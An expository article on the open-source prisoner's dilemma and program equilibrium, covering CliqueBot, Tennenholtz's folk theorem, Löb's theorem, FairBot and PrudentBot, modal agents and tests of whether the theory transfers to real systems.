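# Has the open-source prisoner's dilemma been put to use? Program equilibrium and Löbian cooperation in theory, experiments and real systems

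## The open-source prisoner's dilemma and what it would mean for it to transfer

In the open-source prisoner's dilemma, two people each write a computer program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's source code before choosing. The programs play once, and the people collect the payoffs. In the ordinary one-round game, self-interested players betray each other. In the open-source game, they can cooperate in a way that neither can gain by abandoning, and since the 1980s economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about how much cooperation this allows. It is harder to establish whether anyone has put those theorems to use, partly because "use" can mean several things.

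### Why defection wins the ordinary game

Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out the conventional names for the four numbers: the temptation T = 5 for defecting alone, the reward R = 3 for mutual cooperation, the punishment P = 1 for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S = 0 for cooperating alone. Any numbers with T > R > P > S produce the same problem.

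If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for Row whatever Column does, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same reasoning applies to Column. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 by cooperating.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds that defection is the cautious choice, because it guarantees at least the punishment payoff, while cooperation might yield the sucker's payoff. Cooperation becomes possible if the players expect to meet again, because each can threaten to punish a betrayal in later rounds, but they can't make that threat in a single-round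 game.

### Choosing a program instead of a move

In the open-source version of the game, the players let software choose for them. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) had in mind internet agents such as the eBay proxies that bid on a user's behalf. In his example, two programmers must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each submits a program, and a computer runs both, giving each program access to the other's text. Each program's output is its owner's move.

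This puts one game on top of another. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe the upper one as a game between designers: the designers choose programs, and the programs choose actions. The upper game is the program game. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player gains by replacing only their own. (A program that runs forever never produces a move, so the rules have to exclude that. Tennenholtz used a small language without loops, and Howard proposed a time limit.)

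The simplest programs ignore what they read. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. If players could submit nothing else, the program game would be the old dilemma with extra typing. The interesting program is this one:

> If the opponent's code is identical to this program's code, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

Howard called it MIRROR, but it is now usually called CliqueBot, a name from *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014).

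Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. Each program compares the two texts, finds no difference and cooperates, so each player gets 3. If Row instead submits any other program, whether DefectBot or CliqueBot with a comment added, Column's CliqueBot finds a difference and defects. Row then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, both worse than 3. The same is true for Column, so the pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates while its opponent defects, because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which also cooperate.

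The dominance argument doesn't apply to the program game because it compares Row's two moves while holding Column's move fixed. In the program game, Column's program reads Row's program before it moves, so Column's move can depend on which program Row submits. Row would prefer to submit a program that defects against CliqueBot while CliqueBot cooperates, but no such program exists.

A small table of programs shows what CliqueBot adds and what it leaves alone. Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, draws one with slightly different payoffs. With the payoffs above it becomes:

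| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| DefectBot | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| CliqueBot | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

The two equilibria are CliqueBot against CliqueBot and DefectBot against DefectBot. Source-code access adds a cooperative equilibrium but doesn't remove mutual defection. Nakayama points out that evolution would favour the cooperative one among these three programs, since CliqueBot does as well as DefectBot against DefectBot and better against its own kind. Howard had made the same point earlier with an imaginary tournament in which five defectors and five copies of MIRROR all play one another once. With Howard's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each defector collects 9 points and each MIRROR 13.

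### How a program recognises itself

CliqueBot needs its own text to compare with the opponent's. It can't simply contain a full copy of itself, because the copy plus the instructions for using it would be longer than the program.

Howard's way around this works in English as well as in code. The text consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions say to check that the first part of the other text matches the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks, so one quoted copy is enough for both checks. Programmers call this technique quining. Howard's appendix implements it in BASIC, with 18 lines of instructions, the same 18 lines stored as data, and a final END. The program reads another BASIC program and prints either "Same Program" or "Different Program".

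One objection is that two identical programs are really a single player, so nobody is playing a prisoner's dilemma. Howard replied that the programs needn't be identical throughout. A more elaborate program could inspect only the subroutine its opponent uses for the prisoner's dilemma and cooperate if that part matches its own, even if the two programs differ in everything else they do. He also noted that one could write two programs, P and Q, that each recognise and cooperate with the other but not with copies of themselves.

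### A result that people kept rediscovering

The economist Ken Binmore came up with the idea of letting players inspect each other's algorithms. He suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a program's full text) written on their foreheads. LaVictoire and colleagues note that he still regarded cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

Preston McAfee described the self-recognising program in an unpublished 1984 paper that used the mathematical theory of computable functions. Howard came up with it independently and learned of McAfee's paper only as his own was about to go to print in 1988. He was responding to a philosophical argument that Anatol Rapoport had discussed in the 1960s. It held that two perfectly rational players in the same position must reason alike, so each should cooperate in the knowledge that the other will too. Howard found this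 "clearly an unusual argument" and replaced the people with programs to give "reason alike" an exact meaning. In a 1998 book on bounded rationality, the study of players with limited reasoning power, Ariel Rubinstein then discussed games between machines that read each other's descriptions.

Tennenholtz's 2004 paper supplied the name "program equilibrium", a formal definition and a theorem covering games with any number of players. Caspar Oesterheld, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University who has written several papers on the subject, told Filan in the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) that researchers had reinvented the setting about three times and that all the early papers arrived at the same program. This suggests that the construction is natural, but also that the idea did not spread widely in its first twenty years.

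### What else can happen in equilibrium

Mutual cooperation is only one of the outcomes that programs can sustain in equilibrium. Tennenholtz's second theorem describes all of them using two definitions. A combination of payoffs is feasible if some choice of strategies produces it, including random strategies such as "cooperate with probability 0.6". It is individually rational if each player gets at least their threat point, the lowest payoff the other players can force on them when they respond as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, Column can hurt Row most by defecting, and Row's best response then earns 1. Row's threat point is therefore 1, and by symmetry so is Column's.

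The theorem is that the payoffs available in program equilibrium are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, and the original ones concern repeated games. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) explain that players in a repeated game deter deviation by threatening to punish it in later rounds. Programs that read each other can punish within the same round, because they detect the deviation before anyone moves.

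To prove that every such outcome can occur in equilibrium, Tennenholtz writes one program for all the players to submit. It stores an agreed strategy for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. When it runs, it compares every other player's program with its own text. If player j's text differs, it plays its part in holding player j to the threat point. If every text matches, it looks up which player it is acting for and plays that player's agreed strategy, so identical programs can take different actions. Conversely, no equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma can leave a player with less than 1, since that player could switch to DefectBot and get at least 1 against any program.

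Oesterheld gave Filan an unequal example. Row always cooperates, and Column cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the averages are:

- Row: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8
- Column: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8

Row is getting a poor deal and would like to cooperate less. But any program that cooperates less has a different text, and Column's program defects against a different text, so Row would get at most 1. Row therefore keeps its current program, which gets it 1.8. Column would like to defect all the time, but Row's program also defects against a different text, so Column would get at most 1 instead of its current 3.8.

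The deal can get worse for Row. If Column cooperates only a third of the time, Row averages 1 and Column about 4.33, and Row loses nothing by leaving. Below a third, Row does better by leaving, so the arrangement collapses. The theorem therefore rules out Row always cooperating while Column always defects, but it allows many less extreme unequal outcomes.

(Tennenholtz's players randomise independently, with no shared coin to coordinate them. In some games that shrinks the set of feasible payoffs. Here it costs nothing, because mutual cooperation pays each player more than the average of T and S, and mutual defection pays less.)

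### A stray space, and too many equilibria

CliqueBot has a practical defect, which Howard noticed straight away. If someone inserts extra spaces in one line of his BASIC program and changes the stored copy to match, the new program still recognises itself, but it and the original do not recognise each other, so they defect. A population of such programs splits into types that cooperate only within their own type, even though the differences between types have no effect on what the programs do. LaVictoire and colleagues compare the result to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

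Differences in wording can prevent cooperation just as differences in spacing can. In Oesterheld's example, a programmer writes "if the programs are different, defect; otherwise cooperate". This is CliqueBot's rule with the clauses swapped, but CliqueBot defects against it. Two people who can talk beforehand can agree on a text. Agreeing is much harder if they write their programs years apart, or if the programs do a lot besides play this one game.

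No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether the two behave alike, as van der Hoek and colleagues point out, and this rules out the obvious repair of comparing what the programs do instead of how their text looks. One partial repair is a list of acceptable partners, but then each author has to anticipate the others. Nakayama's version accepts a family of programs that descend from a common ancestor, for instance by adding redundant instructions. The family can in general be infinite, provided that a finite procedure can check whether a program belongs to it.

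Nakayama proves that there is always a program outside the family that computes exactly the same function as the members. It cooperates with every member, as the function prescribes, but the members don't recognise it, so they defect and it gets the sucker's payoff. A program can therefore be exploitable even if it behaves exactly like an unexploitable one.

Most of the later theory looks for robust cooperation, which survives harmless differences between the two programs' code. Some researchers have the programs search for proofs about each other. Others, beginning with Oesterheld (2018) in *Robust program equilibrium*, have them simulate each other. Robustness remains an informal idea. Oesterheld told Filan that people don't usually build it into the definition of equilibrium, and that a game theorist who came to his conference poster found this odd. What counts as a harmless difference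 probably depends on the game. It's clear enough that an extra space or semicolon is harmless, but much less clear whether an opponent who cooperates 95% of the time differs harmlessly from one who always does.

The other weakness is that the folk theorem allows many outcomes and gives no way to predict which will occur. It allows payoffs of 3 each, 1.8 and 3.8, 3.8 and 1.8, and 1 each. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a similar result for conditional commitments, which are binding promises whose content depends on what the other party has committed to, and describes their potential as "essentially unlimited". Folk theorems for repeated games have the same problem. A designer can learn from such a theorem that a good equilibrium exists, but not how to reach it.

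The two weaknesses also make each other worse. Suppose Row submits the program for the even split, and Column submits the program under which Column cooperates 60% of the time. Both programs can cooperate, and both outcomes are equilibria, but the texts don't match, so each program punishes the other and both players get 1. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call equilibria that rest on exact comparison "extremely fragile". They can fail because the players disagree about the terms, as well as because of a typing error.

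### Four tests of transfer

Researchers have disagreed about how close the setting is to real life. Tennenholtz presented it as a response to an economy of software agents that was already arriving. Critch and colleagues write that real agents can increasingly inspect each other's workings, as when one company reads another's bylaws. LaVictoire and colleagues, however, wrote that access to an opponent's source code "would be unusual even among artificial agents", and treated it as a limiting case to start from.

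Transfer here means that someone uses one of the results, or that the behaviour it predicts appears, in a system that nobody built to illustrate the theory. Evidence for it comes in very different strengths, and four tests, from the least demanding to the most, help to keep them apart:

1. People can write the programs and run them, and the programs do what the theorem predicts.
2. Learning agents show the predicted behaviour without anyone writing the strategy for them.
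3. Existing systems meet the assumptions of the theorems.
4. The designers of a working system relied on the results.

Running the programs is more a precondition for transfer than an example of it, but it can be hard. Some of the theorems concern programs with unlimited time to search for proofs, which no computer can run as stated. For those results, it matters whether a finite version exists, how long it takes to run, and how well it does against programs written independently by people with different approaches.

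In learning agents, the predicted behaviour is hard to distinguish from unconditional cooperation. An agent that cooperates with everybody has learned to be CooperateBot, and the theory predicts that others will exploit it. An agent showing the predicted behaviour cooperates with programs that will cooperate back, defects against DefectBot, and behaves differently when the experimenter hides the opponent's code. Tests of language models need extra care because the models' training text contains plenty of discussion of the prisoner's dilemma.

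The assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Each side must be able to read the rule that will actually decide the other's action. That rule must not change after the other side has read it, and it must be able to depend on the other side's rule, not just on the other side's past behaviour. For the theory to explain any cooperation that results, repeated dealings, reputation or the courts must not already account for it. Many real arrangements have one or two of these features. For instance, an auctioneer may publish the algorithm that picks the winner while the bidders keep their own methods private.

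Reliance on the results is the hardest to show, because it requires a record, in the design or from the people who made it, that they chose some feature because of a theorem and would have built the system differently without it. Resemblance isn't enough. People were saying "I will if you will" long before 2004, and Tennenholtz proposed program equilibrium partly to give that sentence an exact meaning. A system of matching pledges could therefore satisfy every assumption in the theorems even if its builders had never heard of them. A citation in the opening paragraph of a design document isn't enough either.

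## Theorems on programs that prove facts about each other

A stray space is enough to stop two CliqueBots from cooperating, because CliqueBot looks only at its opponent's text. A more robust program would respond to what the opponent does. The simplest way to find out what a program does is to run it, so Row might submit this:

> Run the opponent's program, giving it this program's code to read. Then make the same move that it makes.

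This works against CooperateBot and DefectBot, but against a copy of itself the program never produces a move. Row's program starts Column's program, which starts a second copy of Row's program, which starts a second copy of Column's, and so on without end. Each copy must wait for the next one's output before it can produce its own.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues had programs look for proofs about each other instead. The same six people wrote the shorter paper that named CliqueBot. Both papers came out of a workshop that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, held in April 2013.

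A proof can establish what a program will do without anyone running it, just as a proof can establish that two odd numbers add up to an even one without anyone trying examples. A program that searches for proofs checks candidates one after another and never has to run its opponent, so the endless nesting disappears. That doesn't guarantee that the search will succeed, but when two programs each look for a proof that the other will cooperate, such a proof exists because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic.

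### What it means for a statement to be provable

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is a formal system for reasoning about whole numbers. It has axioms, such as the principle of mathematical induction, and fixed rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof in PA is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A computer can check such a list.

PA can also express facts about programs. Every program has a Gödel number, so "program X cooperates when it reads program Y" becomes a long statement about numbers. Proofs have Gödel numbers too, so for any statement φ, PA can express the statement that some number encodes a PA proof of φ. Logicians write this statement as □φ and read it as "φ is provable".

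Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, separates □φ from the similar-looking "PA proves φ". "PA proves φ" is a claim that people make about PA from the outside. □φ is a sentence of arithmetic, which PA can use as a line in its own proofs. Three facts govern how it behaves there:

- If PA proves φ, then PA also proves □φ, because PA can verify a given proof step by step.
- PA proves that if □φ and □(φ → ψ), then □ψ. (The arrow means "if … then".) One only has to put the two proofs end to end.
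- PA proves that if □φ, then □□φ. This is the first fact again, established inside PA.

PA cannot prove every instance of a fourth principle, "if □φ, then φ", although most mathematicians believe that whatever PA proves is true. Let φ be a contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. Then "if □⊥, then ⊥" amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove this claim unless PA is inconsistent.

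### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published an exact account of when the fourth principle is available. If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. So PA can prove "if this is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can prove outright. Levine points out that Gödel's theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction.

The short proof starts with any sentence φ for which PA proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma lets sentences of arithmetic refer to themselves, much as quining lets programs refer to their own source code. It gives a sentence ψ that is equivalent in PA to "if ψ is provable, then φ".

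1. PA proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ, by the construction of ψ.
2. Now reason inside PA, and suppose □ψ. By line 1, the statement □ψ → φ is then provable too.
3. On the same supposition, □ψ is itself provable, by the third fact about the box.
4. Together, lines 2 and 3 yield a proof of φ. So PA proves □ψ → □φ.
5. PA also proves □φ → φ, by hypothesis. So PA proves □ψ → φ.
6. By line 1, that is equivalent to ψ. So PA proves ψ.
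7. By the first fact, PA proves □ψ.
8. Lines 5 and 7 give φ.

(With "true" in place of "provable", the same steps would let anyone prove anything, a puzzle that logicians call Curry's paradox. Löb's version escapes because line 5 needs a premise that PA usually can't supply.)

MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced an introduction to Löb's theorem by Patrick LaVictoire, explains briefly that the theorem illustrates what happens when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about. A program in the open-source game has to do that because its opponent's move depends on its own.

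### FairBot against FairBot

FairBot follows this rule:

> If PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

FairBot cannot be exploited as long as PA proves only true statements about what programs do, because it cooperates only when there is a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates.

Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) refutes the natural guess that two FairBots will defect against each other. Each FairBot needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself, and neither has code telling it to cooperate without one, so it seems that neither will go first.

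Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove otherwise, in an unpublished draft. Barasz and colleagues give the argument for two separately written FairBots, which shows more clearly how it works than the case of two identical ones. Let A be the statement that Row's FairBot cooperates with Column's, and B the statement that Column's cooperates with Row's. From the definition of FairBot, A holds exactly when B is provable, and B holds exactly when A is provable. Then:

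1. PA proves □B → A and □A → B. Both follow from reading the code.
2. So PA proves that if □A and □B, then A and B.
3. PA proves that if □(A and B), then □A and □B, because a proof of two statements together contains a proof of each.
4. Lines 2 and 3 combine: PA proves that if □(A and B), then A and B.
5. Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as φ. So PA proves A and B.

Since PA proves B, Row's FairBot finds the proof it is searching for and cooperates. Column's FairBot also cooperates, since PA proves A. Neither program commits before the other.

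No similar argument leads to mutual defection. FairBot defects when it finds no proof that its opponent cooperates, so to prove that FairBot defects, PA would have to prove that some statement has no proof in PA. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a proof that any statement is unprovable would also prove that PA is consistent. Gödel showed that PA, if consistent, cannot prove this.

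*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes RaifBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. With "defects" in place of "cooperates" in the five lines above, Löb's theorem makes two RaifBots defect against each other, even though RaifBot sounds more generous than FairBot because it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt. Two copies of a program of this kind make whichever move requires a proof. RaifBot also loses to FairBot. PA can't prove that FairBot defects or that RaifBot cooperates, because each of those moves depends on a proof being missing. RaifBot therefore cooperates and FairBot defects, so FairBot gets 5 and RaifBot gets 0.

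An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) shows that two FairBots are also a program equilibrium. Suppose Row switches to another program. Column's FairBot cooperates only if that program does, so Row gets at most 3, the same as before.

This equilibrium is far sturdier than the one between CliqueBots. The two authors can use different programming languages, different variable names and different ways of encoding programs as numbers. They can even use different formal systems, provided that both include a common system in which Löb's argument goes through and which can establish that both include it. Barasz and colleagues give the extreme case of a FairBot that reasons from PA plus "PA is consistent" and another that reasons from PA plus "PA is inconsistent". Their axioms contradict each other and they still cooperate. (The FairBot with the false axiom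 does lose its guarantee against exploitation, because it can now prove false things about its opponents.)

People trying to define a different program have also reinvented FairBot. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* develops James Payor's idea for a program that cooperates if PA proves "if this program provably cooperates, then the opponent cooperates". This condition looks more complicated than FairBot's, but the proof of mutual cooperation is simpler because it needs no special sentence like ψ. *Is there only one FairBot?* explains that the two rules are logically equivalent. If independent designers tend to write equivalent programs, there is more reason to hope that they could cooperate without first agreeing on a text.

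### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, when it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues count this as a serious fault. They suspect that people who see rewarding a trusting partner as a good feature do so because they picture CooperateBot as a person.

Their counterexample is someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus also has two possible moves, since it could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, whatever the host does. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to spread the virus in return. Someone who cared about the welfare of viruses would have different payoffs and would not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

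PrudentBot corrects the fault with an additional check:

> Cooperate if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. Otherwise, defect.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. CooperateBot fails the DefectBot check because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 5. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable, because it cooperates only when it finds a proof that the opponent will too.

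The DefectBot check has to use a stronger system because it searches for a proof that a program defects. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot because no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot. A proof that FairBot defects therefore has to assume that PA is consistent. PA can't prove this, but PA+1 has it as an axiom.

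Running both checks in PA+1 would not solve the problem. Two PrudentBots cooperate only if each can prove that the other defects against DefectBot, and that proof would then have to assume that PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 can't prove. The DefectBot check must use a stronger system than the cooperation check, but any stronger system will work. A higher system such as PA+10 would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it easier to exploit.

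If a program provably cooperates with FairBot, it can treat CooperateBot differently only by looking at how its opponent treats some other program. Choosing DefectBot for this test seems arbitrary, and a commenter on the post about Payor's idea called it "a little hacked". Barasz and colleagues proved that if a program bases its move only on what it can prove about the opponent's treatment of itself, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot, then it must cooperate with CooperateBot too. Once PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates back. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates as well, so the program can prove the same thing about both opponents and treats them alike.

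### Working out a match without finding a proof

Matching these programs by hand means constructing a new argument from Löb's theorem for each pair. Barasz and colleagues found a general method by restricting attention to modal agents. A modal agent is a program whose action is defined by a formula about what is provable of its opponent. If X is a modal agent and Z is any opponent, then

X cooperates with Z ↔ φ(Z cooperates with X, Z cooperates with Y₁, …, Z cooperates with Yₙ).

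The double arrow means "if and only if". Y₁ to Yₙ are simpler modal agents that X uses as test cases. The formula φ can contain "and", "or", "not" and the box, and every reference to the opponent's behaviour must sit inside a box, so that X responds only to what is provable. The four programs so far have these formulas:

| Program | Cooperates if and only if |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always |
| DefectBot | never |
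| FairBot | □(opponent cooperates with FairBot) |
| PrudentBot | □(opponent cooperates with PrudentBot) and □(if PA is consistent, opponent defects against DefectBot) |

(Proving something in PA+1 is the same as proving in PA that it follows from PA's consistency, so PrudentBot's formula needs only one kind of box.)

These formulas belong to provability logic, which has the box and the ordinary logical connectives but leaves out the rest of arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, logicians have studied it as a subject of its own since the early 1970s. It is much simpler than PA. In particular, a computer can decide whether any formula is one of its theorems, which no computer can do for PA.

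A match between two modal agents is a pair of equations, each of which refers to the other. Such equations can have more than one solution, like "p if and only if p", which holds whether p is true or false, or no solution, like "p if and only if not p". Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge ran into both problems in an earlier attempt to have programs respond to each other's outputs. The fixed-point theorem of provability logic rules out both problems when every p on the right-hand side is inside a box. The equation then has a solution that doesn't mention p, and all its solutions are provably equivalent. Every match between modal agents therefore has exactly one outcome, which depends only on the two formulas.

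There is also a procedure for computing the solution, which *fixed point theorem in the finite and infinite case* sets out. It fills in a table one level at a time, starting from level 0:

- Level 0 describes the hypothetical case in which PA is inconsistent. Everything is then provable, so every statement that begins with a box is true.
- Level 1 describes the case in which PA is consistent but PA+1 isn't, level 2 the case in which PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 isn't, and so on.
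- At any level, □φ is true if φ is true at every lower level.

A box depends only on lower levels, and the opponent's behaviour appears only inside boxes, so each row of the table follows from the rows before it and there is always exactly one solution. The values eventually stop changing. According to *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, a formula with n boxes settles by level n. The settled value is what the program actually does, on the usual assumption that these systems are all consistent.

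When FairBot plays an identical FairBot, the equation is "p if and only if □p". At level 0 the boxed statement is true, so p is true. At level 1, p is true at every lower level, so it is true again, and the same reasoning applies at every later level. ContrarianBot, another program in *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates and otherwise cooperates. Against itself the equation is "p if and only if not □p", which makes p false at level 0 and true from level 1 on. Two ContrarianBots therefore cooperate, but PA can't prove that they do.

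FairBot against PrudentBot takes more work. PrudentBot needs to know how FairBot treats DefectBot, so that comes first. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if □(DefectBot cooperates). The boxed statement is true at level 0, like everything with a box, and false from level 1 on, because DefectBot never cooperates at level 0 or anywhere else. Writing C for cooperate and D for defect:

| Level | FairBot against DefectBot | FairBot against PrudentBot | PrudentBot against FairBot |
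|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C |
| 1 | D | C | C |
| 2 | D | C | C |
| 3 | D | C | C |

At level 1, FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot because PrudentBot cooperated at level 0. PrudentBot checks that FairBot cooperated with it at level 0, which it did, and that FairBot defected against DefectBot at every lower level where PA is consistent. FairBot passes the second check because PA is inconsistent at level 0, the only lower level. The same reasoning repeats at every higher level, and both programs cooperate.

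Now suppose that PrudentBot made its DefectBot check in PA. Level 0 would then count, and at level 0 FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. The check fails from level 1 on:

| Level | FairBot against the weaker PrudentBot | The weaker PrudentBot against FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C |
| 1 | C | D |
| 2 | D | D |
| 3 | D | D |

Both programs end up defecting. The weaker PrudentBot fails in the same way against a copy of itself.

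Applying the method to every pair of the four programs gives the following payoffs, with the row program's first:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| DefectBot | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column. Any pairing of FairBot and PrudentBot is an equilibrium. *modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* adds that FairBot with PrudentBot is a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning the two players can't both gain by changing their programs together. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no such equilibrium, because two defecting players would both gain by switching to cooperation together. DefectBot against DefectBot is still an equilibrium, as it was when the alternative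 was CliqueBot.

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, two of the paper's authors, wrote a Haskell program that does these calculations. A user defines modal agents as formulas, and the solver works out how any two of them play against each other. The group used it to check the paper's results. It also helped them find new agents, and they came up with PrudentBot only after they had the solver to test candidates. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the formulas.

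The solver can compute the outcomes of these matches on an ordinary computer, even though the proof searches that define the agents may never end. Its practical use is limited, however, because it takes modal formulas as input. Before it could be applied to two arbitrary programs in BASIC or Python, somebody would have to establish that each one behaves as some modal formula prescribes, and many programs don't.

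### What counts as a harmless difference

Modal agents are robust in a precise sense. Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if PA proves that they make the same move against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent always makes the same move against behaviourally equivalent opponents. Extra spaces, reordered clauses or a different programming language in the opponent's code don't change the agent's move, as long as PA can prove that they don't affect the opponent's behaviour. CliqueBot treats some equivalent opponents differently, so it isn't a modal agent.

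A modal agent looks for proofs of a few specific facts about its opponent and defects if it doesn't find them. It doesn't have to determine whether two whole programs behave alike, which is undecidable.

Ignoring the text also has a drawback. JustBot, another of the paper's examples, cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot does the same, so the two programs make identical moves against everyone. But JustBot checks how its opponent treats FairBot even when the opponent is playing against JustBot. A program that cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against all others can therefore exploit JustBot and get 5. No modal agent can do this, because modal agents cannot treat JustBot and FairBot differently. Nakayama had found a similar gap between behaviour and safety in families of self-recognising programs.

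### Why no modal agent is best

If any program can be an opponent, no program, including PrudentBot, is the best one to submit against all of them. This is trivially true because, for any program X, someone could write an opponent that defects against X's exact text and cooperates with everything else.

The question has no better answer for modal agents, even though they can't single out a text. If two modal agents behave differently towards even one modal agent, then some third modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. The paper's example of a perverse opponent is TrollBot, which cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot therefore cooperates with CooperateBot but not with PrudentBot, which sensibly defects against DefectBot.

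Barasz and colleagues reply that nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot, and that PrudentBot is "good enough" against the modal agents that people are likely to write. That is plausible, but PrudentBot also does badly against some much less contrived opponents. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* proposed a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This program is unexploitable and cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, but PrudentBot defects against it. Proving that the program defects against DefectBot requires assuming that PA+1 is consistent, and PrudentBot looks only for a proof in PA+1 itself. Both programs therefore defect and get 1, whereas FairBot would have got 3 against it. This also refutes the statement in Arbital's *Modal combat* that PrudentBot dominates FairBot.

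Raising PrudentBot's DefectBot check to PA+2 would fix this match, but a program with one more layer of "PA proves that" would break it again. The paper generalises the problem with WaitFairBot, a series of programs numbered by K. In the level-by-level table, WaitFairBot defects at every level up to K, so up to that point it looks the same as DefectBot. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot has settled on defection by some level. If K is larger than that level, the agent will never reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot, because a modal agent checks only a fixed number of levels.

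The authors left open whether a weaker but still interesting standard of optimality exists. According to a later comment on Arbital's page, the evidence suggests that none does.

Cooperation is also unusually easy to reach in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual cooperation is the one outcome that symmetrical players would obviously pick. Barasz and colleagues note that in other games the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn the problem into one of coordination or bargaining, but do not help solve it. For example, three programs that must divide a fixed prize by majority vote, and lose it if no majority agrees, can read each other's code perfectly and still have no basis for choosing which majority should form. Löb's theorem thus removes CliqueBot's sensitivity to wording, but not the other weakness of program equilibrium, the problem of choosing among many possible deals.

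### Unlimited search

No one could submit FairBot, as defined here, to a real contest. Against DefectBot no proof of cooperation exists, so a search with no limit on proof length runs forever and never reaches the instruction to defect. LaVictoire and colleagues assume the agents have access to an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a statement is provable. In the longer paper the agents are, strictly speaking, formulas of arithmetic.

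The longer paper calls this substitution a "bait-and-switch". It justifies the substitution on the grounds that logicians have versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, from which an interested reader could construct programs that always halt. Critch's 2016 paper supplied such a version, and Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since checked results of this kind by computer.

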